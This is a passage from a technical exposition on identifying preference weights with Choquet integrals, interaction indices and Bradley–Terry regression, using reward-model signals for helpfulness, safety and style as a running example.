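Halving the value functions of helpfulness and safety gives their group α = 2, while style keeps α = 1. The group has a capacity of 0.6 and style has a capacity of 0.4, so D = 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6.

| Coefficient | Original | After halving f₁ and f₂ |
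|---|---|---|
| m({1}), helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| m({2}), safety | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| m({1,2}), both | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| m({3}), style | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A response with original values (4, 2, 1) scores 2.0 in the original model, and one with values (1, 2, 3) scores 1.9. In the new model their values are (2, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1, 3), and they score 1.25 and 1.1875. Every total is 0.625 times its original value, so no preference has changed.

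### Importance and interaction indices

Analysts usually summarise a capacity by giving each criterion one number for its overall importance. Marichal's *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid* explains that ν({i}), the capacity of criterion i alone, is not enough for this, because a criterion with ν({i}) = 0 may still add a great deal when combined with other criteria. When the aggregation function is the minimum, for instance, each criterion on its own has a capacity of 0.

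The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. Add the criteria to an empty set one at a time, in random order, and record how much the capacity rises when criterion i joins. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average rise:

φ(i) = Σ [t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] × [ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T)], summed over all sets T without i

where t is the number of criteria in T. In Möbius form, the criteria in each set share its coefficient equally. Helpfulness therefore gets 0.2 + 0.3/2 = 0.35.

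| Shapley value | Original | After halving f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.4375 |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Style | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Style falls from the most important criterion to the least important, although the rater would make exactly the same choices. A much smaller change, shrinking f₁ and f₂ by just over an eighth, is enough to put helpfulness ahead of style. Shrinking them by more than three eighths puts safety ahead of style too.

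Marichal reports a result that helps explain this. The Shapley value of a criterion equals the average gain in the total when that criterion rises from 0 to 1 and the others take random values between 0 and 1. In the original model, raising helpfulness from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 + 0.3f₂, which is 0.2 when safety is 0, 0.5 when safety is 1, and 0.35 on average. The Shapley value is thus a swing weight averaged over the levels of the other criteria, and like any swing weight it depends on the range. After the halving, a rise of 1 in helpfulness represents twice as large an improvement.

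Marichal also gives axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. For example, a criterion that never adds anything must have an importance of 0, and the importances must add up to 1. These axioms determine one set of importances for a given capacity, but they don't help choose among capacities when many fit the same preferences. Marichal avoids that problem by assuming that all criteria share one scale.

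The interaction index measures how far two criteria complement or duplicate each other. For criteria i and j, it averages

ν(T ∪ {i,j}) − ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T ∪ {j}) + ν(T)

over all sets T that contain neither, giving each T the weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The index lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the criteria complement each other and negative if they are partly redundant. In Möbius form, it adds up the coefficients of all sets that contain both criteria, after dividing each by the size of the set minus 1. For helpfulness and safety the index is 0.3 in the original model and 0.375 after the halving.

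Some conclusions from these indices hold under every permitted rescaling:

| Conclusion | Original | After halving | Always holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness is 1.4 times as important as safety | 0.35/0.25 | 0.4375/0.3125 | Yes |
| Helpfulness and safety complement each other | 0.3 | 0.375 | Yes, but the size varies |
| Style has no interaction with helpfulness | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Style is more important than helpfulness | 0.40 against 0.35 | 0.25 against 0.4375 | No |

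Timonin points out that the index is always zero for two criteria from different groups. But a zero index doesn't prove that two criteria belong to different groups. Suppose three criteria each have a capacity of 0.4, each pair has 0.6, and all three together have 1. The highest value then gets a weight of 0.4, the middle one 0.2, and the lowest 0.4. Any two criteria are partly redundant when the third has the lowest value and complementary when it has the highest. These effects cancel in the average, so every pair has an index of 0 even though all three criteria interact.

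To keep the indices meaningful, Timonin suggests treating the model as a sum of Choquet integrals, one per group, and interpreting each separately. Dividing the coefficients for helpfulness, safety and their interaction by their group's capacity gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, both before and after the halving. So on any permitted scale, helpfulness has 58% of the importance within the group and safety 42%.

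Comparing groups requires stating the range over which each signal changes, as in the additive model. Suppose the original value functions are f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂/2 and f₃ = x₃ in terms of the raw signals. Raising helpfulness from 0 to 1 and safety from 0 to 2 together adds 0.6, and raising style from 0 to 1 adds 0.4. The joint improvement is worth 1.5 times as much as the style improvement, and the halving does not change this ratio.

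The same caution applies when analysts use judgments of importance as an input. They often ask a decision maker whether one criterion is more important than another, or whether one pair of criteria interacts more strongly than another, and require the fitted capacity to agree with the answer. If the criteria belong to different groups, the answer only helps to select a scale and can't correct the model's account of the person's choices.

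### What the hotel study assumed

*Discovering the hotel selection preferences of Hong Kong inbound travelers* (Li, Law and colleagues, 2013) used the Choquet integral to help hotel managers understand their customers. This is the TripAdvisor study that Timonin criticises for treating the stars on all criteria as one scale. As Timonin describes it, the researchers sorted reviewers into categories such as American businessmen and European families. For each category, they looked for the capacity that best predicted a guest's overall mark from the marks for price, location and other criteria, allowing interactions only between pairs of criteria. They then used Shapley values and interaction indices to show which criteria and combinations mattered to each category.

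The study assumed a common scale, so its capacity could be unique even for criteria that don't interact. Timonin argues that without this assumption, a model with two or more interaction groups supports comparisons of importance only within each group. The data might still show that price matters more than location to European families, but only if the two criteria are in the same group.

Comparisons between types of traveller have the same problem. Suppose two types weight location and price equally, but one gives only half as many stars for the same difference in location. Each of its location stars then represents twice as large a difference, so its fitted weights, scaled to add up to 1, become 2/3 for location and 1/3 for price. A manager would wrongly conclude that this type cares more about location, when it only uses the stars differently.

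Timonin also objects that treating stars as numbers makes the gap between one star and two equal to the gap between four and five. If the gaps actually differ, this can produce an interaction where none exists. Suppose a guest rates two equally important criteria from one to three stars and adds their values, but the first step up is worth twice the second. The three levels then have values of 0, 2/3 and 1. An analyst who assumes 0, 1/2 and 1 and fits all nine combinations by least squares gets ν({1}) = ν({2}) = 5/9. These add up to more than 1, so the criteria appear partly redundant, with an interaction index of −0.11.

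Fitting the value functions together with the capacity would remove both assumptions, and Timonin expects it would also improve the fit. But there may no longer be a single list of importances for all criteria.

### Hierarchies of criteria

When there are many criteria, a single capacity becomes too large to interpret. Bresson and colleagues instead arrange the criteria in a tree and use a small Choquet integral at each step. In their house example, garden and garage combine into one score, which combines with floor area into a comfort score. The distances to a large road, public transport and the city centre combine into an accessibility score. Comfort, accessibility and price then give the total. With one number for every subset of inputs, the four integrals need 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 numbers, whereas a single integral over all seven criteria needs 128.

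Bresson and colleagues prove that if two models on the same tree give every option the same score, they have the same value functions and capacities. The value functions must be continuous and every criterion must have some effect, but the criteria don't have to interact. The theorem therefore covers an ordinary weighted sum, even though no ranking of the options can determine its weights.

This is possible because, as the first section required, every value function runs from 0 to 1 and the analyst knows the overall scores, not only the ranking. In a model with a single Choquet integral, an option with the best level on every criterion in a set S and the worst on the others then scores exactly ν(S). When S contains only one criterion, this score is that criterion's swing weight. The halving in the earlier example is no longer allowed, because f₁ and f₂ would stop at 1/2.

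A ranking would not be enough even with the ranges fixed. Suppose the score is the minimum of two value functions that each run from 0 to 1. Squaring both functions changes the scores but leaves the ranking and the ranges the same.

The rule that values run from 0 to 1 is a convention for criteria in different groups, since other ranges would describe the same preferences. For criteria that interact, the rule implies that their worst levels match and their best levels match, which may be false. In the running example, helpfulness 1 matches safety 2. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 3 and safety from 0 to 4, their top values in helpfulness points are 3 and 2, and no shared multiplier and constant can turn both into 1. A Choquet model that follows the rule therefore can't reproduce this rater's preferences exactly.

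### Reading the tree off the boundaries

Bresson and colleagues go on to show that the scores can reveal the tree itself. Within each of several regions the total is a single weighted sum of values, and the boundaries between these regions show how the criteria are grouped. Adapting one of the paper's examples, let each name stand for the value on that criterion, and suppose that

- substance = ½ helpfulness + ½ min(helpfulness, safety)
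- total = ½ style + ½ min(style, substance)

The weighted sum changes at three boundaries:

- helpfulness = safety
- style = helpfulness
- style = ½ helpfulness + ½ safety

A single Choquet integral changes its weights only where two criteria have equal values. If the weights change where style equals the average of helpfulness and safety, then the model combines helpfulness and safety before comparing them with style.

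The general procedure works from the top of the tree downwards:

1. Link two criteria whenever they appear on the same side of some boundary.
2. Treat each set of linked criteria as one branch. A criterion with no links is a branch by itself.
3. Repeat within each branch, using only the boundaries whose criteria all belong to it.

In the example, helpfulness and safety form one branch and style forms the other. The only boundary left within the first branch is "helpfulness = safety", which puts the two criteria on opposite sides and so splits the branch into single criteria. The procedure works because an integral changes its weights only where two of its inputs are equal, and each input comes from a separate branch. The procedure ignores boundaries that involve only one criterion, such as "safety = 2", which come from kinks in a value function.

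The tree is unique only under two further conditions. H1 requires the inputs of every integral in the tree to form a single interaction group. The rater with coefficients 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 violates H1, because style interacts with nothing. A single integral over the three criteria produces this rater's scores, but so does a tree that first combines helpfulness and safety into

(1/3)f₁ + (1/6)f₂ + (1/2) min(f₁, f₂)

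and then adds 0.6 times the result to 0.4 times the value of style.

H2 requires every integral to have at least two non-zero Möbius coefficients. Together, H1 and H2 exclude an integral that is only a minimum. If substance were min(helpfulness, safety), the total above would equal ½ style + ½ min(style, helpfulness, safety), which a single integral can express without a tree.

Bresson and colleagues call their conditions mild, but H1 excludes every weighted sum. If a developer computes a quality score from several signals and then adds a style score, no one can tell from the totals that the calculation had two stages. H1 and H2 matter only for finding the tree, so an analyst who already knows the tree doesn't need them.

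The theorem also assumes that the models' scores are exactly equal. Bresson and colleagues leave open whether two models with nearly equal scores must have nearly equal parameters, which is the more relevant question for noisy data. They do report that in earlier experiments with a given tree, training seemed to converge to a single solution.

### Networks that are not trees

In a tree, each criterion enters in only one place, but in a general network of Choquet integrals, a criterion may feed into several integrals. The parameters are then no longer identifiable, even if the analyst knows every score and all values run from 0 to 1.

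Two different networks can compute the median of three values. One takes the minimum of each pair and then the maximum of the three results. The other takes the maximum of each pair and then the minimum of the results. For values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the first network's pairwise minimums are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the second's pairwise maximums are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so both return 0.5. The networks agree on every other set of values too, but someone who inspected the integrals that combine the pairs would conclude from the first network that the rater wants both criteria in a pair to be good, and from the second that one good criterion is enough.

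Bresson and colleagues note that such networks can represent any continuous function made up of linear pieces. Their trees are less flexible, but under the stated conditions an expert has only one set of weights to check.

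## Choosing comparisons that can reveal the weights

The uniqueness theorems assume a complete ranking or a complete set of scores, and no rater can supply either. An analyst has to choose a limited number of comparisons, and many possible ones wouldn't help identify the weights. If one response is better on every criterion, for example, any model with positive weights predicts that the rater will prefer it. A workable order is to vary two criteria at a time, search for ties, test whether an additive model can hold, look for jumps in the trade-off rate, and only then fit a model.

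### Two criteria at a time

The basic tool is the matching question. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two electric cars that differ only in range and price. One has a range of 200 km and costs €30,000. At what price would the other, with a range of 400 km, be equally good? One driver answers €34,000 and another €43,000. Some matching questions have no answer, because no available change on one criterion makes up for the change on the other.

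People can name a price that would make two options equally good, but they can hardly name such a reward-model score, so the analyst can find the tie from their choices instead. Suppose a rater compares a response with helpfulness 1 and safety 2 to one with helpfulness 0.9 and a safety level somewhere between 2 and 4. If the rater prefers the second response when its safety is 3, the analyst tries 2.5 next; otherwise, the analyst tries 3.5. Seven such choices narrow the interval containing the tie from a width of 2 to about 0.016.

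Exact ties can determine a whole additive model if every value function is made of straight pieces with known breakpoints. Auriau and colleagues set the slope of the first piece on criterion 1 to 1, which fixes the unit. The analyst then uses a matching question to find the slope of the first piece on criterion 2, and further questions to find the slopes of the remaining pieces. The analyst repeats this with criterion 1 and each other criterion.

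A finite number of questions is provably enough even for two people whose answers are not labeled by person. Questions that stay within one piece of each value function give the two people's slopes, and questions that cross a breakpoint show which slopes belong to the same person. A developer who records who gave each answer does not need to do this matching.

### Test additivity before fitting anything

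Triple cancellation, the rule about comparing gaps, gives a test with only four comparisons. Take the rater from the two-criteria example, with value functions f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂/2 and capacities of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The analyst, who knows none of this, offers a gain of 0.7 in helpfulness for a loss of 0.6 in safety, from four starting points:

| Starting response (helpfulness, safety) | Response after the trade | Rater's answer |
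|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.6) | (3.7, 0) | tie |
| (3, 4.6) | (3.7, 4) | tie |
| (1, 0.6) | (1.7, 0) | tie |
| (1, 4.6) | (1.7, 4) | prefers (1.7, 4) |

In an additive model, the first two ties mean that the safety steps from 0 to 0.6 and from 4 to 4.6 have the same value. The third tie means that the helpfulness step from 1 to 1.7 has that value too, so the last comparison would also have to be a tie. But this rater's totals for that comparison are 1.26 and 1.76. No choice of value functions can remove the contradiction, so a kink can't explain it.

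Timonin proves that two criteria don't interact if triple cancellation holds for them at all their levels and for every fixed combination of levels on the other criteria. Testing only one such combination can miss an interaction. Suppose helpfulness, safety and style interact only through a term proportional to min(f₁, f₂, f₃). If the analyst tests helpfulness and safety with style fixed at a value below both, this term stays constant and the test detects no interaction. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with the other criteria at high and low levels. There are three pairs to test with three criteria and 21 with seven.

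If every test passes, an additive model is a reasonable choice, and the analyst can report swing weights with their ranges. If a test fails, the analyst next locates the jumps in the trade-off rate at several levels of helpfulness and checks whether they lie on a rising curve. Triple cancellation should then hold again among responses on the same side of the curve.

Whether the extra work of fitting a Choquet integral instead of a weighted sum changes any decision depends on the options. Lust's *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts* gives an example with four options, which score (18, 10, 10), (10, 18, 10), (10, 10, 18) and (14, 12, 11) on three criteria. No weighted sum ranks the last option first, but a Choquet integral with capacities of 0.2 for each criterion and 0.4 for each pair does, giving it 11.8 and each of the others 11.6.

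Lust then draws capacities at random and asks how often the best option is one that no weighted sum could select. For the sets of options where this is most likely, the chance is 25% with two criteria and about 44% with three, and it approaches 100% as more are added. For other sets, it can be zero. These figures assume a fixed common scale. If the value functions are free to vary, an additive model can rank any undominated option first.

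### A dean ranks eight students

Bouyssou and colleagues use a well-known example to show what goes wrong when an analyst skips these steps and fits a Choquet integral to raw scores. A dean compares students by their marks, from 0 to 20, in mathematics (M), statistics (S) and language (L). The dean cares more about language than statistics when a student is good at mathematics, and more about statistics than language when the student is bad at it.

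| Preferred student (M, S, L) | Other student (M, S, L) |
|---|---|
| B (16, 11, 9) | A (16, 13, 7) |
| C (6, 13, 7) | D (6, 11, 9) |
| F (14, 15, 8) | E (14, 16, 7) |
| G (9, 16, 7) | H (9, 15, 8) |

The preferences for B and C rule out a weighted sum of the marks. Both comparisons set two marks in statistics against two in language, so B's win requires a larger weight on language and C's win a larger weight on statistics. A Choquet integral of the raw marks can reproduce these two preferences, but not the other two. The totals are

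- E = 7 + 7ν({M,S}) + 2ν({S})
- F = 8 + 6ν({M,S}) + ν({S})
- G = 7 + 2ν({M,S}) + 7ν({S})
- H = 8 + ν({M,S}) + 6ν({S})

All four students have their highest mark in statistics and their lowest in language, so the same weighted sum applies to all of them. F beats E only if ν({M,S}) + ν({S}) is less than 1, and G beats H only if it is more than 1.

This contradiction disappears if the marks need not share a scale. Suppose a 14 in mathematics is worth as much as a 16 in statistics, while every other mark of these four students keeps its face value. F is then better at mathematics than at statistics, which changes the weights used in F's total. With a capacity of 0.6 on each of {M}, {S} and {M,S}, F beats E by 12.8 to 12.4 and G beats H by 12.4 to 12.2. If a 16 in mathematics is worth 18, the same capacity also reproduces the preferences for B and C.

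The dean's answers therefore rule out the common scale for raw marks but are consistent with the Choquet model. They don't establish the figure of 0.6, because with the same value functions, any number strictly between 0.5 and 1 on those three sets fits all four preferences. The capacity of language alone could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Answers that no Choquet model fits

A model this flexible should be tested in ways that could show it is wrong. Bouyssou and colleagues construct two patterns of answers that no Choquet model can produce, whatever the value functions and the capacity.

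The six-comparison pattern is the earlier counterexample with six levels on each of two criteria. Number the levels of helpfulness and safety from 1 to 6, in rising order. The pattern consists of

- (1, 5) ~ (2, 4) and (3, 4) ~ (1, 6), but no tie between (3, 5) and (2, 6)
- (4, 2) ~ (5, 1) and (6, 1) ~ (4, 3), but no tie between (6, 2) and (5, 3)

Each line violates the Thomsen condition. A Choquet rater can produce either line but not both.

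To run the test, the analyst picks helpfulness levels 1, 2 and 3 and safety level 4. Two matching questions give safety levels 5 and 6, and one more comparison completes the line. The analyst then repeats this with high helpfulness and low safety. For the test to work, the analyst must know the order of the levels, which the reward signals are supposed to provide.

The eleven-comparison pattern uses three criteria and needs no ties. A rater compares two equally helpful responses, one safer and the other better written, as the helpfulness of both rises together through eleven levels. An additive rater always prefers the same response, because the shared level of helpfulness cancels. If the preference alternates at every step, no Choquet model fits.

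The proof works by counting intervals. The two responses' four values on safety and style divide the scale into at most five intervals. With eleven levels of helpfulness, at least three consecutive levels must fall in the same interval. Each response's weights stay the same within that interval, so the difference between the two totals changes at a constant rate as helpfulness rises and can't reverse sign twice.

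Five alternating answers are enough. When helpfulness has the lowest value in both responses, or the highest in both, it gets the same weight in each, and the difference between their totals stays constant. That difference can rise or fall only in the three middle intervals, so the preference can switch at most three times.

### What a finite set of answers leaves open

If the value functions are fixed, the Choquet total of a response is linear in the capacity, so each preference adds one linear inequality. For example, if a rater prefers values of (2, 2) to (4, 1), then 2 > 1 + 3ν({1}), so ν({1}) is below 1/3. The capacities that satisfy all the inequalities form a polyhedron, which with two criteria is a polygon inside a square. With more criteria, analysts often shrink the polyhedron by allowing interactions only between pairs, an assumption that doesn't come from the rater's preferences.

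If the value functions are also free, the inequalities contain products of capacities and values. The set of models that fit is then generally not convex, so the average of two models that fit may not fit. Suppose the data require a weight times a value to be at most 0.1. A weight of 0.9 with a value of 0.1 satisfies this, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a value of 0.9. Averaging the two gives a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.5, and their product, 0.25, exceeds the limit.

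Goujon and Labreuche (2013), in *Holistic Preference Learning with the Choquet Integral*, reduce the search to two linear problems and solve them in turn, each time trying to minimise the number of examples the model gets wrong. This gives the analyst one fitted model but doesn't show how different the other fitting models are. Timonin warns that even with unlimited data, the capacity is far from unique if the data contain too few violations of triple cancellation.

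### When to trust the sign of an interaction

An analyst may care less about the exact capacity than about whether two criteria complement or duplicate each other. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria*, call a positive, negative or zero interaction necessary if it holds for every capacity that fits the answers, and possible if it holds for at least one. They assume that the value functions are known and share a scale.

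If the answers contain no ties, they can't prove that two criteria don't interact. Suppose a capacity fits the answers and gives the two criteria an interaction index of zero. Dividing all its values except that of the full set by 1 + ε makes the index positive, and if ε is small enough, all strict preferences stay the same. In one example with four options and ε = 0.25, the index rises from 0 to 0.1 while the order of the options stays the same.

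Comparisons between extreme responses reveal even less about the weights. Suppose each response scores either 1 (good) or 0 (neutral) on helpfulness and on safety, and a rater ranks "good on both" first, then "only helpful", "only safe" and "neither". Capacities of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety fit this ranking and give an interaction index of 0.5, but capacities of 0.9 and 0.8 also fit it and give an index of −0.7.

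Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues prove that when all comparisons are of extremes and contain no ties, some capacity that fits them makes every interaction positive. Ties don't change this unless the answers imply that the best response gets no worse when one criterion drops from good to neutral. Except in that case, comparisons of extremes can never prove that criteria are redundant.

Comparisons that use intermediate levels can reveal the weights. If the rater prefers "only helpful" to a response with a value of 0.6 on both criteria, ν({1}) is above 0.6. If the rater also prefers "only safe" to that response, ν({2}) is above 0.6 too, and the interaction index is below −0.2.

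For other sets of answers, a linear program can test the sign of the interaction. The analyst requires the index to be zero or positive and looks for a capacity that satisfies every strict preference by some margin. If none exists, the interaction must be negative. To test whether it must be positive, the analyst instead requires the index to be zero or negative.

Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues apply the test to a manager who rates job candidates on education, experience, age and interview. The manager states two preferences and one tie. One capacity that fits these statements gives an interaction index of −0.5 for education, experience and age, and another gives 0.5.

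### Letting the answers choose the next question

Questions are more informative when each depends on the answers so far. In *Incremental elicitation of Choquet capacities for multicriteria choice, ranking and sorting problems*, Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017) ask the rater to compare two responses. One has the top value on some set A of criteria and the bottom value on the rest, and the other has the same value λ on every criterion. The first scores ν(A), the capacity of A, and the second scores λ, so the answer shows which is larger. The answer also limits the capacities of other sets, because adding a criterion to a set never lowers its capacity. Enough of these questions determine every capacity value as closely as the analyst wants.

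Their method usually stops much earlier, because its goal is a good recommendation. Suppose ν({1}) lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A response with values (0.9, 0.1) then scores between 0.3 and 0.5, while one with values (0.35, 0.35) scores 0.35. Recommending the first could lose up to 0.05 and recommending the second up to 0.15, so the method recommends the first. It chooses the next question to make this worst-case loss, called the minimax regret, as small as possible whatever the answer. It stops once the loss is small enough, even if the intervals around the weights are still wide.

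*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) also starts from a polyhedron, in this case of possible utility functions, and designs comparisons between lotteries. Its lotteries can have many outcomes, whereas those in earlier methods typically had one or two.

The search for jumps has to come before the questions that Benabbou and colleagues use, because those questions require a common scale and the answers can't show that the scale is wrong. Suppose the analyst assumes that equal raw scores match, when for our rater helpfulness 1 matches safety 2. The analyst takes 0 and 1 as the bottom and top of both signals and compares each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with responses of the form (λ, λ). The rater's total for (λ, λ) is 0.65λ, so the ties come at λ = 0.46 and λ = 0.15. The analyst would report these as the capacities, with arbitrarily narrow intervals,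 although the correct values are 0.3 and 0.2.

### Comparisons from RLHF data

Preference data for RLHF usually come from responses that a model happened to write. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) calls learning from a given dataset like this passive, and distinguishes predicting which option someone prefers from estimating the utility function itself. A reward model can predict preferences well while the weights remain unknown.

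A developer can generate many responses to one prompt, score them, and select pairs that nearly agree on all signals but two. This selection is necessary because a developer can't request a response with exact scores, such as 1.7 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. Editing responses may supply some of the missing score combinations, but an edit meant to change safety can easily change helpfulness too.

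The pairs should all come from the same prompt, because each Bradley–Terry signal has its own unknown constant for every prompt. If the rater's trade-off rate jumps at a safety score of 2 on one prompt, the same jump might appear at 5 on another. Pooling the two prompts could then make a sharp jump look like a gradual change. Pooling doesn't cause this problem if the model is additive.

Correlated signals reduce the number of useful pairs. If safer responses also tend to be more helpful, one response is better on both signals in most pairs, and the rater's choice doesn't reveal how they trade one off against the other. The remaining pairs may all offer similar terms. Suppose the rater has a constant trade-off rate, the most safety they would give up for one unit of helpfulness, and always refuses to give up two units. This shows that the rate is below 2, and more pairs on the same terms would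 add nothing. To get a lower bound, the developer needs pairs where the rater can gain a unit of helpfulness by giving up less safety.

Other combinations may be missing because they can't exist. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a surveillance system that people judge partly by whether it places an intruder in the right zone and how precisely it locates the intruder. A system that gets the zone wrong can hardly get the position right. Likewise, a flat refusal to a dangerous request won't contain detailed instructions, no matter how many refusals the model writes.

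Each kind of gap leaves something different undetermined:

| Gap in the data | What remains undetermined | What the developer can still report |
|---|---|---|
| One response wins on both signals in every pair | The whole trade-off | Only that more of each signal is better |
| All responses lie on one side of the curve of matching levels | Whether the criteria interact, and the capacity of each | The trade-off rate on that side |
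| Jumps appear at only one level of helpfulness | The slope of the curve, and whether the jump is just a kink | The two trade-off rates and where they change |
| Both responses in every pair have the same style score | The weight of style | Trade-offs among the other criteria, at the observed levels of style |

### Reporting a range

When several sets of weights fit the data, the developer can report the smallest and largest value each weight can take. With fixed value functions, this requires two linear programs per weight, one to minimise it and one to maximise it under all the data's constraints.

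Suppose an additive rater would give up half a unit of safety for one unit of helpfulness, but not two units. If both value functions are linear, the trade-off rate is between 0.5 and 2 units of safety per unit of helpfulness. For swings from 0 to 1 in helpfulness and from 0 to 2 in safety, the weight on helpfulness is then between 0.20 and 0.50. The report should state the swings and the linearity assumption with these numbers.

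Reporting a separate range for each capacity value can suggest combinations that don't fit the preferences. With the value functions that accommodated the dean's preferences, ν({M}) can be almost anything between 0 and 1, and ν({M,S}) almost anything between 0.5 and 1. But F beats E only if 2ν({M,S}) − ν({M}) is below 1, which rules out ν({M}) = 0.2 together with ν({M,S}) = 0.9. A developer can avoid this by publishing the constraints, or a few very different capacities that satisfy all of them.

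If the value functions are also uncertain, the developer can repeat the calculation for several plausible shapes and report the widest range found. The true range may be wider, because an untried shape might fit the answers with more extreme weights.

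## Estimating from noisy comparisons

The ranges above are reliable only if every answer is accurate. Real raters contradict themselves, and one mistake can leave no weights that satisfy all the constraints. An analyst with noisy data therefore models how often a rater chooses each response. The meaning of the estimated weights then depends on how much the analyst treats as known about the scores.

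### Regression on fixed scores

The simplest design takes the reward scores as given and fits a logistic regression to the overall choices. If sᵢ(x) is the score of response x on criterion i, then

log-odds of choosing x over y = β₁[s₁(x) − s₁(y)] + … + βₙ[sₙ(x) − sₙ(y)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of criterion scores as the overall score. Each coefficient βᵢ is the weight on one criterion score, in units of the noise in the rater's choices. If the noise doubles, all the coefficients halve but their ratios stay the same. So β₁/β₂ is the trade-off rate between the first two criterion scores, provided the rater's values are linear in them.

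To see what happens otherwise, consider the earlier rater, who values each doubling of helpfulness as much as raising safety from 0 to 1. Suppose each of these steps adds 1 to the log-odds, and the analyst collects the same large number of answers to each of the first three comparisons below. The analyst then fits two regressions, one using the raw helpfulness score and the other using its base-2 logarithm, a monotone transformation.

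| Comparison (helpfulness, safety) | Rater chooses the first | Raw score predicts | Logarithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) or (1, 0) | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| (4, 0) or (2, 0) | 73% | 77% | 73% |
| (1, 1) or (1, 0) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| (8, 0) or (4, 1), not used in fitting | 50% | 81% | 50% |

The coefficient on safety is 1 in both regressions. The coefficient on helpfulness is 1 with the logarithm but 0.61 with the raw score, so one analyst would report equal weights and the other would report that safety counts for more. The raw score also fits worse and fails badly on the new comparison.

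More answers to the same questions won't correct the coefficient of 0.61, which is a compromise between two comparisons that the raw score can't fit together. The first comparison alone would give a coefficient of 1, and the second alone would give 0.5. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* makes the general point that the data determine a probability of preference for each pair, and that a Bradley–Terry model may or may not be able to represent those probabilities.

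The first contribution of that paper (2026) is a condition for when it can.

Changing only the unit of a score changes its coefficient but not the fit, unless the regression penalises large coefficients. The fit can therefore help the analyst choose the shape of a scale but not its unit.

Recent studies of language models use this design with scales that the researchers chose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) shows a model two options that differ on four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, and codes the levels as −1, 0 and 1, which makes the step from low to medium as valuable as the step from medium to high. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits the choices of 19 language models that act as judges, using 50,013 pairs of responses. It records only which response has more of each attribute, and it normalises the coefficients within each judge. This makes the judges comparable,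 since they all face the same coding. But a large coefficient on correctness could mean that a judge gives correctness a lot of weight, or that the pairs differ more in correctness than in other attributes.

That study's results depend on which pairs are compared. Picking the more verbose response matches the reference label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

The scale problem also arises when researchers compare what people say they value with what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how much more weight people put on helpfulness if they call it important. The estimate is 0.69 when importance is measured relative to a person's other ratings, 0.50 when it is the standardised raw rating, and 0.44 when it is a rank. These estimates aren't comparable in size because their units differ. The rank estimate also has a standard error of 0.28, so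 the evidence that there is any effect depends on how importance is coded.

### Unknown increasing functions of the scores

An analyst who trusts only the order of each signal can let every score pass through an unknown increasing function gᵢ:

log-odds of choosing x over y = [g₁(s₁(x)) − g₁(s₁(y))] + … + [gₙ(sₙ(x)) − gₙ(sₙ(y))]

If two responses differ only in helpfulness, every other term cancels and the log-odds equal the difference in g₁. With enough such pairs, or enough independent variation in the scores, the choices determine each gᵢ up to an additive constant. A monotone transformation of a reward signal no longer matters, because gᵢ absorbs it.

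The functions gᵢ are the additive value functions vᵢ from conjoint measurement, all measured in units of the noise in the overall choices. As before, the only weights to estimate are swing weights over stated ranges.

Fitting this model is easy when the scores have few levels. The analyst replaces each coefficient with one non-negative parameter per step between neighbouring levels. The table's example has three steps, two for helpfulness and one for safety, and all come out as 1. Four attributes with three levels each need eight step parameters instead of four coefficients. The log-likelihood is still concave, so standard software can find the best fit. Continuous scores need bins or smooth curves, and the analyst's choice then determines the answer between the bins' edges.

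Comparisons can also show that the model is wrong. Since the three steps are equal, the rater should choose (2, 0) over (1, 1) half the time. If the rater chooses it 65% of the time, either the criteria interact or the noise isn't the same for all pairs. The second explanation is quite likely, because responses that differ in one respect are easier to compare, as with Savage's two bicycles. Comparisons near a tie are the safest evidence on trade-offs, since two responses with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen under any symmetric noise.

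If the analyst doesn't know the form of the noise, Kallus's argument applies to the total, and one unknown multiplier remains. This multiplier is the same for all the criteria, so the ratios of helpfulness gaps to safety gaps can still be identified.

### Objectives that nobody has scored

Sometimes a developer has no separate reward signals and hopes to discover the objectives from overall judgements. Ordinary choices aren't enough, because they reflect only the total. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators prefer either option, call them equally good, or, as an added answer, call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. Developers commonly discard "incomparable" answers, though they show where objectives conflict.

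The model gives each option a hidden utility on each of d objectives. Let δ be the list of differences in utility between the first option and the second. The four answers have these scores:

- prefer the first: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- prefer the second: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ₁, …, δ_d) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the four exponentials. The parameters α and β describe how readily the annotator gives the last two answers, and γ describes sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and the last two answers ruled out, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

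Take two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first option is better by 4 on both, the standard deviation is 0 and the annotator prefers it 94% of the time. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the sum is 0 and the annotator answers "incomparable" 78% of the time.

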